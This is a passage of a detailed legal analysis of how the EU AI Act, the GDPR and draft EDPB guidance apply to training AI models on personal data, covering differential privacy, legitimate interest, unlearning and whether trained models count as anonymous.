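Recital 69 and Articles 4a, 10, 15 and 53 don't mention differential privacy. EU lawmakers knew of the technique, because they had listed it alongside anonymisation and synthetic data in a recital to the Data Governance Act of 2022. The measures in Recital 69 are examples, so a provider may use differential privacy and cite it in its documentation, but none of these provisions guarantees that a particular ε will be enough.

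### Dates, enforcers and fines

The AI Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready (Recital 2). The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be at least partly objective, but worried about its effect on fundamental rights. They suggested keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as transparency.

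| Duty | Applies from | Main enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on scraping faces for recognition databases | 2 February 2025 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Documentation and public summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by the first date | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Conditions for using special categories to find bias (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4%, under the GDPR |
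| Articles 10, 11 and 15 for hiring, credit and other Annex III uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | National authorities or the AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Articles 10, 11 and 15 for medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |

The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but it is the lower one for small and mid-sized companies that breach the high-risk duties.

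High-risk systems already on the market when Articles 10, 11 and 15 take effect have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For hiring tools, the articles take effect on 2 December 2027. A tool trained carelessly on scraped CVs in 2026 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to meet these requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The GDPR has no such exemption for older systems, and it already applies to the CVs.

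Which authority enforces the Act depends partly on who built the underlying model. If a company develops both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool that uses it, the AI Office supervises the tool. A national authority supervises the same tool if a start-up builds it on someone else's model. National authorities supervise medical devices in both cases. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, order a company to give it access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

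Before any of these authorities gets involved, the provider of a hiring tool normally assesses its own compliance. The provider decides what counts as an appropriate defence against confidentiality attacks and signs a declaration that the tool conforms to the Act. European standards may eventually define an appropriate defence more precisely.

### Guidelines on how the two laws fit together

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, and they have missed several expected dates. In November 2025, the EDPS expected the guidelines early the next year (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026, a draft was due for consultation "in the coming months" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia thought a draft could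 come soon and a final version by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*). Pliauškaitė's review of November's developments, dated 3 December, doesn't mention the guidelines, and a final version this year now looks unlikely.

Roccia reports that they will cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may also allow companies to combine the GDPR's data protection impact assessment and the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment in one document. Certain deployers of high-risk systems must carry out the fundamental rights assessment from December 2027. The AI Omnibus already lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. EDRi fears that this could become a shortcut that reduces fundamental rights to data protection.

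The guidelines would help developers most by explaining which measures count as "state-of-the-art" under Article 4a. An EDPB official told Roccia's conference that meeting the AI Act's transparency duties can help a company show accountability under the GDPR. A provider that documents ε, δ and the unit of privacy for the AI Act could use the same record to answer a data protection authority. The authority would still have to decide whether the figures were good enough.

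## When the GDPR allows training on personal data

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a lawful reason even to copy the woman's CV from her website, because collecting, storing and cleaning personal data count as processing, just as training does. Differential privacy affects only the training step, so it helps with some of the GDPR's duties but not others.

The most detailed EU text on scraped data is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which the board adopted on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. It covers private organisations that train generative AI on data scraped from outside sources. It doesn't cover an organisation's own records, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes has to work from the GDPR itself. The draft doesn't mention differential privacy, although it calls for protection against the attacks that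 the technique limits.

### Purpose, notice and minimisation

A controller must collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. This rule is awkward for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know how customers will use it. The EDPB recommends that such a developer state its objective in developing the model, for example whether it is commercial or scientific.

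The hospital collected its notes to treat patients. Unless the patients consent or a law provides for the new use, it has to check that training a model is compatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists safeguards, such as encryption and pseudonymisation, among the factors to consider. Differential privacy could also count as a safeguard, since it makes a leak less likely, but it can't make an unrelated purpose compatible.

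Developers must also tell people that they are using their data, and differential privacy has no role in this duty. Someone who scrapes millions of pages usually can't contact everyone, so the EDPB accepts a public notice where individual contact would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's contrasting example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on recent discussions among 5,000 members of a closed group, with their full names and email addresses, has to inform each member. The EDPB also suggests publishing the scraped web addresses in a searchable form where possible. The woman could look up her own site in such a list, but the AI Act's public summary would probably leave it out.

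Data minimisation limits a controller to the personal data it needs. The EDPB says this doesn't forbid large training sets, but the developer should decide what it needs before scraping. It should leave out sites used mainly by minors and sites that refuse scraping through technical measures such as robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. It should then filter out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and replace real data with synthetic data where feasible.

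Differential privacy doesn't reduce the amount of data a developer collects. It can encourage more collection, because the same amount of noise distorts the results less when averaged over more records. It could help indirectly if one team used a differentially private generator to make synthetic records and everyone else worked with those instead of the originals.

### The three steps of legitimate interest

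The developer also needs a legal basis. Consent rarely works for scraping, because the developer has no contact with the people concerned. The EDPB says that publishing a page doesn't amount to consent to scraping, even if the site has no robots.txt file. Most private developers therefore rely on legitimate interest. They must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

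The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives the examples of building a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud and improving the detection of threats to an information system. Developers can usually meet this condition, and using differential privacy does not affect whether they do.

For necessity, the developer must show that the processing serves the interest and that no equally effective method would intrude less on people. The EDPB's examples of less intrusive methods are narrower scraping, pseudonymised data and synthetic data. A regulator could also ask why the developer did not train with differential privacy, which is less intrusive than ordinary training on the same records. The developer could reply that the noise added for differential privacy makes the model less accurate, so the method isn't equally effective. That argument works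 only if accuracy really drops, which a developer would struggle to prove without having tried DP-SGD on its task.

In the balancing test, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB mentions people's interest in controlling their data, the risk of deepfakes, and the risk of a "chilling effect" if people censor themselves because they feel watched. The developer must consider how sensitive the data are, how likely each harm is with the developer's safeguards in place, and whether people could reasonably have expected this use.

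Differential privacy reduces the risk that the model reveals someone's data, which is one of those harms, so it counts in the balancing test. It doesn't give people control over their data or change what they could reasonably expect. In one of the EDPB's examples, a platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to admit only humans) and states that its users' data may not be used for AI. Its users can't reasonably expect a developer to train on their posts, and training with a small ε doesn't change that.

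If the balancing test goes against the developer, the developer can still try to change the result with mitigating measures. Paragraph 66(i) of the draft includes measures against "memorisation, regurgitation or attack", with deduplication as the example. The list is not exhaustive, and differential privacy fits the description better than deduplication because it limits what a model can retain even from a passage that appears once.

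In paragraph 65, however, the EDPB says that measures the GDPR already requires don't count as mitigation. Differential privacy therefore doesn't count if the duties on design and security already oblige a developer to use it. The EDPB doesn't apply this distinction strictly, since its own list of mitigating measures includes deleting unnecessary data, which minimisation already requires. A developer of a large general-purpose model could also argue that differential privacy goes beyond its existing duties, because few such developers use it. That argument is weaker for a hospital with 10,000 patients' notes, where the risk is higher and fine-tuning with differential privacy is more practical.

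Opinion 28/2024 suggests other measures that give people more control. A developer could wait between collecting data and using it, or offer an opt-out that people can use without giving a reason. It could also let people report memorised data and then assess whether it can make the model unlearn that data.

### A voice generator and a text model

The EDPB illustrates the balance with two opposite cases. In Example 6, an organisation collects many publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. It can't rely on legitimate interest because it takes no additional measures to protect the data or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse.

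In Example 7, an organisation builds a text model using only freely accessible content that the people concerned have clearly made public themselves. It excludes copyrighted material that it has no right to use. It also limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy. The EDPB writes that in this case the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

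The two examples differ in too many ways to show which measure matters most. One developer took no extra measures and the other took almost all of them, while most real developers are somewhere in between. Differential privacy would strengthen one of the second developer's measures, but the woman's CV would still fit the example only because she posted it herself. A colleague's blog post about her illness would not fit, however little of it the model retained.

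Differential privacy wouldn't solve the voice generator's problem either. If the company trained with each speaker as the unit of privacy, the model would be much less able to reproduce a voice from its training data. But many voice tools can imitate anyone from a short clip that the user supplies, and the guarantee doesn't cover that clip. The company would need other measures against impersonation.

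### Special categories that a scraper picks up by accident

A developer needs both a legal basis and an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to process special categories of personal data. The EDPB accepts that, even with filters, scrapers will pick up some of this data, such as a forum post in which a man describes his depression. To deal with this, it draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The court held that Article 9's prohibition applies to a search engine only within its operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, this means the operator checks a link when someone asks to have it removed from the results for their name.

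The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can cover scraping for AI under four conditions:

- The developer's processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's.
- The sensitive data are incidental and residual, and the developer did not mean to collect them.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data the scraping will bring in, and so to prevent it.
- The developer takes measures to prevent the data from spreading.

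The comparison with a search engine is the weakest point, because its operator can remove a link soon after a request, while a developer can't easily remove a fact from a model's weights. A court might find this difference decisive.

Under the measures in paragraph 74, the developer filters sources before collection and deletes sensitive data as soon as it finds them. During development, it must use testing and output filters to prevent extraction and "provide assurance regarding state-of-the-art resistance to privacy attacks". After release, someone has to monitor the outputs constantly.

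The demand for assurance is the part of the draft closest to what differential privacy provides. Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks somebody tried, the guarantee also limits attacks that nobody has invented. But a guarantee of ε = 8 per text sequence would be poor assurance if the man wrote about his depression in fifty posts. The EDPB also asks for tests and filters, so the guarantee wouldn't replace them.

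It is unclear what "state-of-the-art" requires. If it means the strongest known protection, developers who do not use differential privacy may have to explain why. If it means the best protection in common use, deduplication and standard attack tests may be enough for now. The EDPB wants developers to keep looking for better techniques, so the requirement could change as private training improves.

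None of this helps the hospital, which uses health data on purpose. It needs its patients' explicit consent or another exception, such as those for healthcare and scientific research, which depend partly on EU or national law. Differential privacy could be one of the safeguards the GDPR requires for research, but it isn't an exception in itself. The AI Act's exception for finding bias doesn't cover ordinary training.

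### Design, security and impact assessment

Article 25 requires data protection by design. The controller must build suitable measures into its processing, taking account of the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people. It must do this both when it chooses its methods and during the processing itself. The timing matters for differential privacy because a developer can add an output filter after training but can't add DP-SGD without training again. Article 25 doesn't require differential privacy in every case, and a hospital could justify another choice if the noise made the model miss serious illnesses.

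Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including protection against unauthorised disclosure. Differential privacy helps prevent disclosure through the model, but the original notes still need encryption and access controls. Article 32 also calls for regular testing of security measures, so a developer shouldn't rely on the privacy proof without checking the software.

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The GDPR specifically lists large-scale use of special categories of personal data as high-risk processing. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the controller must consult its regulator before starting the processing.

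This is where ε is easiest to use. With it, the hospital could put a number on how much an attacker could learn about whether a man's notes were in the training set, which few other safeguards allow. But the assessment must also cover risks that ε doesn't measure, such as wrong diagnoses. Noise may make these more likely for patients with rare conditions, so the hospital should assess accuracy and privacy together.

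Differential privacy helps most with the duties in Articles 25, 32 and 35. Breaching these can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, the legal basis or people's rights.

### Why private training can't cure unlawful collection

Suppose a developer with no valid legal basis scrapes a patients' forum that blocks scrapers, then trains a model on the posts with a very small ε. The unlawful processing began when the developer copied the posts, and the training method can't change that. Even at ε = 0, where the model would learn nothing from any of the posts, the developer would have collected and stored them unlawfully.

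In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB treats the later use of an unlawfully trained model as a separate question. If the model still contains personal data and the same developer uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes this use unlawful too. If another company deploys the model, it should first check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. It might look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. The depth of the check depends on the risks.

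If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the earlier breach shouldn't affect whether running the model is lawful, because running it no longer involves the original personal data. Differential privacy could therefore protect the later use if it makes the model anonymous in law, but the developer would remain liable for the unlawful collection.

Regulators can fine the developer and order it to delete the unlawful data. According to the opinion, they can also order it to erase the model, if that is proportionate. A strong differential privacy guarantee could help the developer argue against erasing the model, since doing so would remove very little about any one person. A regulator might still reply that the developer shouldn't profit from a model it built on unlawful data. The FTC took a similar position when it made Everalbum delete its algorithms.

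### Objection, erasure and unlearning

If a developer uses a person's data under legitimate interest, she can object for reasons related to her situation. The developer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. She can demand erasure if her objection succeeds or if the developer used her data unlawfully. If the developer can't tell which data are hers, it might not have to act until she supplies something that identifies the data, such as the address of her web page.

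Complying is simple before training. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join even before collection starts, and the developer then leaves out their pages. After training, the developer has to remove her CV from the dataset and keep it out of any later version of the model. The current weights are harder to deal with because, as the EDPB acknowledges, nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model.

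The surest way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Machine unlearning tries to achieve the same result for less money by adjusting the existing weights. A common formal test is whether the adjusted model is statistically close to one trained without that person's data. Under paragraph 74, a developer should consider unlearning in the longer term if special categories of personal data still appear in its model's outputs. The EDPB adds that a method that could guarantee deletion might replace output filters or retraining.

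Differential privacy provides much of this closeness in advance. If the unit of privacy is everything in the training set about one person, ε limits how much the model can differ from one trained without that person's data. At ε = 0.1, unlearning could remove hardly anything, but at ε = 8 the limit is too loose for the developer to argue that there is nothing to unlearn.

The guarantee therefore weakens the case for unlearning one person from the current model, if ε is small and the privacy unit covers all her data. The guarantee is weaker for groups. If 40 related patients ask the hospital to erase their notes, the combined bound at ε = 0.1 is ε = 4, or a factor of about 55. If the 40 share a rare inherited disease, the model might have learned it from their notes together, though the hospital could answer that each patient has an individual right and that each one's own influence is still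 tiny.

A small ε per patient also doesn't settle complaints about the model's output. The model can still name a man's illness by guesswork or inference, and unlearning his notes wouldn't stop that. The hospital might need an output filter, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

Differential privacy can also make retraining safer. When a hospital retrains a model without one patient's notes, an attacker who has both versions can compare them and may learn what the notes contained. If the hospital trained the first version at ε = 1 per patient, the comparison reveals no more about the notes than that guarantee allows, because the second version doesn't use them.

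### Article 88c and the Digital Omnibus

Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but they can't be sure that a regulator or court will agree. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reduce that uncertainty through the Digital Omnibus, which would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR stating that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have had to pass the balancing test, and people would have had an unconditional right to object.

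The member states were divided. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Latvia warned that rules for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. In their compromise text of 15 April, the governments explicitly rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe notes that the EDPB and the EDPS had supported the provision in February, provided it came with safeguards.

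Business groups objected to the Council's change of course, which Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* describes as a step in completely the wrong direction. Industry mainly argues that developers need certainty before they invest, and that an express rule would spare them from arguing separately with each national regulator. By June, most of what remained of the reforms was in recitals and future EDPB guidance. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises this, pointing out that recitals can influence interpretation but don't bind like an article.

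Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and the provision returned in a draft leaked in September, noyb (2026) reported in *AI*. The Council's mandate of 21 October includes it as Article 88bis. According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany had backed the AI provision but joined Austria and Estonia in voting against the whole package. Germany complained, among other things, that the Commission had not assessed the effects of the changes to the cookie rules.

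According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the mandate lets developers rely on legitimate interest and keeps the balancing test. Special categories of data may appear in training data only incidentally. A developer who finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. Training with differential privacy would make the second option easier, because the model would retain less to block. Under another new article, pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them, which could help a start-up that buys pseudonymised patient records.

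The privacy group noyb calls the AI provision "digital expropriation" and says it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. This goes too far if the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen reports. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. It says Article 88bis merely refers to the existing right to object and the existing duty to take suitable measures, both of which would apply anyway. Cornelißen reads the article as extending the right to object so that it covers all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. That would give a new right to people whose data a company uses under a contract, for example, but not to the woman with the CV, who can already object to processing under legitimate interest. She also would not get the right to object without giving reasons, which the Commission had proposed.

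A recital in the Commission's proposal lists "state of the art privacy preserving techniques for AI training" among the safeguards to consider in the balancing test, which would include differential privacy, though the recital doesn't name it. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, reproduces the recital. It is unclear whether the October mandate keeps this wording. Cornelißen mentions only safeguards in general, and noyb finds no material ones in Article 88bis. The recital would not require developers to use such techniques, but those who did could cite it in the balancing test.

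The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. In early October its political camps were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, but that is no longer realistic for this one. A developer who trains on personal data this winter therefore has to pass the balancing test under the current GDPR.

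## When a trained model counts as anonymous

If a trained model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The developer can publish or sell it without a legal basis, and nobody can demand that the developer erase their data from it. If the model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the companies that store or run copies of it. Each company needs a legal basis and has to keep the model secure and deal with people's objections. These duties are hard to arrange once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

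The GDPR applies to training on personal data whether or not the finished model counts as anonymous. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that turning personal data into anonymous data is itself processing. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' notes therefore has to follow the GDPR during training, even if the finished model reveals nothing about anyone.

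### The two parts of the legal test

The GDPR's definition of personal data, information relating to an identified or identifiable person, contains two tests. Information that fails either one is anonymous.

Information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record is about the patient. The value of a house is about a building, but it relates to the owner when a tax office uses it to calculate her tax. Location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes relate to the drivers if the data also show when each driver takes a break.

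Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, a street camera shows several people in black suits and several people with dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. A model that gives a diagnosis for a 52-year-old vet in a small village may identify the vet in the same way.

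Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. According to the EU's Court of Justice, a means doesn't count if the law prohibits identifying the person or if doing so would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, so that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly. A contract isn't a prohibition by law, so licence terms that forbid users to re-identify anyone can only supplement technical protection. Even a legal ban counts for little if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify anyone, since identification can happen by accident. A controller may have to consider identification by neighbours, rogue employees, investigative journalists, cybercriminals and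 foreign intelligence agencies.

### EDPS v SRB and the question of who holds the data

In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the means of matching codes to names.

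Some of the commenters complained that the Single Resolution Board hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor agreed. The General Court annulled his decision because he hadn't examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court of Justice then set that judgment aside, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

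The Court held that an opinion is so closely linked to its author that it necessarily relates to that person. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could look up who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the safeguards nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. The SRB still lost the argument about informing people, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on what that organisation knows.

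EDRi's *When data relate to us* takes the ruling to mean that pseudonymisation doesn't remove data from the GDPR's protection. That is true for an organisation that holds the key, but the Court expressly rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data are personal data no matter who holds them.

The Court also said that if Deloitte passed the comments to someone who could reasonably identify who wrote them, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for everything the new recipient did with them.

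Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes before fine-tuning a model, and the model sometimes reproduces a passage about patient 4471. The hospital can look up who that is, so the passage is personal data for the hospital. A software company in another country may have no realistic way to identify the patient, so the model could be anonymous for that company. But if the company publishes the weights, the patient's neighbours can download them and may recognise the details. The company could then no longer treat the model as anonymous, even if its own staff still couldn't identify the patient.

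### What the EDPB requires of a model

The EDPB had applied the test to AI models nine months before the ruling, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data from its training set, as when it is fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. Other models may still contain personal data that were "absorbed" in their parameters and that someone could recover. The EDPB concluded that regulators must judge each model separately.

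A model is anonymous only if, for each person whose data the developer used in training, the likelihood of somebody obtaining that person's data from the model is insignificant. This covers both extracting the data directly, with little or no use of the model's query interface, and obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should also consider people who might gain access to the model without permission. Regulators may expect a public model to be more resistant to attack than one that only a company's employees can use.

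The words "for any data subject" make this a very demanding test. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, points out that ChatGPT can name the head of Switzerland's data protection authority. Almost any general-purpose model would fail the EDPB's test if it were read literally, because these models answer questions about well-known people whose data were in the training set. The EDPB doesn't go that far, but it says that regulators should by default expect to need a thorough evaluation. A small model that only forecasts demand for hospital beds has a much better chance of passing.

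A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to support the claim. The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may consider:

- how the developer chose its sources, and which ones it excluded
- whether it considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and how it filtered out personal data it didn't need
- whether its training methods reduce overfitting and include "appropriate and effective privacy-preserving techniques (e.g. differential privacy)"
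- what it did to keep personal data out of the model's replies
- code reviews and audits showing that it built the model as planned
- the results of attacks on the model
- records such as the impact assessment, the assumed attackers, and the ratio of training data to parameters

Neither the presence nor the absence of any measure on the list settles whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB introduces privacy-preserving techniques with the word "crucially", so a developer who used differential privacy can expect a regulator to take it seriously. But the EDPB doesn't specify an ε, a δ or a unit of privacy, and it leaves regulators to decide what is "appropriate and effective". It is more cautious about other measures. Output filters may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the weights, and passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried.

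Poor records can be a breach in themselves. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability.

### Three criteria in the 2026 draft

Opinion 28/2024 directs regulators to the latest EU guidance on anonymisation. That was then a 2014 opinion, which the EDPB now intends to replace with Guidelines 02/2026. The board adopted the guidelines for public consultation on 7 July 2026 and accepted comments until 30 October, as Chatzitheodorou notes in *It's all 'relative'*. The board had not published a final version by early December. The law firm SKW Schwarz expected many submissions, partly because the Digital Omnibus negotiations also concern the definition of personal data, so the text may well change.

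The draft has three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same person in another dataset. Answers to an opinion survey are likely to pass if they include no demographic details.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about someone. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one could also affect that person's rights or interests, and it depends on the data rather than on general knowledge.

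Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the controller must investigate whether the failure would let someone single out a person.

No Inference matters most for AI models, because weights don't contain separate records that someone could isolate or match. The EDPB says that someone could break this criterion by prompting a model with known facts about a person to get new ones. It says ordinary generalisation doesn't break the criterion. For example, if a bank's old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, the bank can infer that a new applicant is a high risk. This is allowed under the criterion because the applicant was never in the records. Membership inference is different, for example when a rowing club's supposedly anonymous data reveal that Alex is a member. The EDPB's draft suggests telling such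 cases apart by comparing results with and without a person's record, which is very close to differential privacy.

An inference also has to be reliable enough for someone to act on. In another of the EDPB's examples, a method estimates the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, and nobody can tell which, so it doesn't break the criterion. A developer could make the same argument about a model that produces many plausible home addresses and very few correct ones. Relying on that argument would be risky, because Opinion 28/2024 also mentions inaccurate personal data among the things people may extract from a model.

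### Two approaches, and protection for everyone

Controllers can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the contextual approach, they work out who could get the data and what each of those people could do with them. Under the simplified approach, they ignore such differences and ask whether identification is possible at all. The contextual approach follows the legal standard more closely, but a controller who overlooks somebody's abilities may wrongly declare the data anonymous. A controller using the simplified approach may instead treat anonymous data as personal. The simplified approach isn't a separate legal standard, so a critic can't use it to prove that data are personal. The EDPB suggests that controllers may want to start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if they find a possible attack.

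The contextual approach requires careful judgement. In the EDPB's example, a research institute keeps a table of medical data under strong security. The institute assumes that hackers might still obtain the table, but considers it extremely unlikely that a leak would reach anyone who knows which patients are in it. That reasoning is less reliable for genetic data. Chatzitheodorou points out that even if a person's relatives never receive a dataset, others could still use the relatives' genetic information to identify that person in it.

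Under paragraph 36, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, though the level of protection can vary between people. If a hospital's method protects 9,999 patients but not one man with a very rare disease, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the hospital handles his record separately. The hospital could remove his row from a table, but it has no comparable way to separate his notes from the weights of a trained model. Even a very low average leak rate is therefore weak evidence of anonymity.

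The standard also gets harder to meet over time. In paragraphs 92 and 93, the EDPB writes that most known identification techniques need few resources and run on ordinary computers. It expects that AI agents will make these techniques need even fewer resources, and will reduce the time it takes to gather public information from many places. Each year, developers will find it harder to show that an attack would take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically.

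### Whether weights hold personal data at all

Some regulators have said that language models contain nothing to anonymise. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that these models store no personal data, so keeping a copy of one isn't in itself processing under the GDPR. Denmark's regulator took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

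The Hamburg regulator bases its argument on how models break up text. The name Mia Müller becomes four tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", just as "he" does in *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The regulator considers this a fact about the German language, not about Mia Müller. It argues that tokens, unlike IP addresses or vehicle identification numbers, don't point to a particular person or thing. It concludes that the information in the weights doesn't relate to anyone, so the question of identification never arises.

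The regulator also doubted that extraction attacks prove otherwise. A model may produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and an attacker would need the training data to rule that out. Such attacks take expertise and money, and some may be illegal in Germany. In Hamburg's view, people can still ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot produces about them, but they have no such rights over the model itself. Nor does unlawful training make it unlawful for others to use the model.

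The argument about tokens would also imply that a hospital's notes on a hard disk are not personal data, since they too are stored as strings of small units that mean nothing individually. Nobody doubts that the notes are personal data. The status of stored information should depend on whether someone can get it back. Hamburg replied to a similar objection, about encryption, that a key restores an encrypted text in full, while nothing can restore a model's whole training set. But recovering a single sentence can be enough to harm a patient. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues for treating models as personal data, starting from evidence that most of them memorise at least a small part of their training text.

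Zhang and Mireshghallah later recovered Enron email addresses from DeepSeek-V3.1, and coincidence doesn't explain those either. An attacker doesn't always need the training data to check a result, and may be able to test an email address by sending a message to it. After EDPS v SRB, it is difficult to claim that a memorised opinion doesn't relate to the person who wrote it.

Still, EDPS v SRB was about written comments, not model weights, and the EDPB's opinions don't bind the courts. A court could side with Hamburg, at least for models from which nobody has extracted anything. VISCHER takes a position in between and regards the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model is anonymous depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to type that prompt in a given application. In a hospital, where doctors enter patients' names all day, this condition is easily met.

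France's regulator, the CNIL, accepts the EDPB's test and has turned it into a procedure. It published its guidance on 22 July 2025 (Bouguettaya, *France*) and an English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, in January 2026. Anyone who trains a model on personal data should first look for signs of memorisation, such as names or exact birth dates in the data, rare cases, duplicates, a large number of parameters for the amount of data, and training without a guarantee such as differential privacy. A lack of these signs doesn't prove that the model is anonymous, and in most cases the developer then has to attack the model, starting with the easiest methods.

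The CNIL goes further than the EDPB on models that aren't anonymous but that the provider has put inside a system that limits access and filters replies. Use of such a system may fall outside the GDPR, provided that tests show an insignificant likelihood of extraction and that no user, even a malicious one, can reach or recover the model itself. The provider should give users enough documentation to check this.

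### One model, offered in two ways

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 patients' notes without differential privacy. It publishes the weights for researchers and runs a website where people can query the model through a filter that blocks names and addresses. A researcher using the weights prompts the model with one patient's name, and it outputs her diagnosis, which nobody has managed to get through the website.

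| | Downloadable weights | Filtered website |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | The weights contain no personal data, but a reply that names the patient is personal data | The same, and the hospital must deal with requests about inputs and replies |
| EDPB | Not anonymous, because extraction works for one patient | The model behind the website is still not anonymous, because direct access counts |
| CNIL | The GDPR applies to the model | Use of the website could fall outside the GDPR, but only if users can't get the model |

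Because the hospital published the weights, anyone who uses the website can also download the model and run it without the filter, so the hospital can't meet the condition on access under the CNIL's approach. If the hospital had offered only the website, people using it might have had no GDPR duties for the patients' data in the model. The hospital would still have had those duties, since it holds both the weights and the original notes. This fits EDPS v SRB, in which the SRB could identify the authors and Deloitte perhaps could not.

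The hospital would be unwise to rely on Hamburg's view, although it would suit the hospital best. The EDPB issued its opinion later, addressed it to all the EU's data protection authorities, and told them to consider evidence like the extracted diagnosis. Even Hamburg recommends that organisations running a model themselves add their own filters against extraction.

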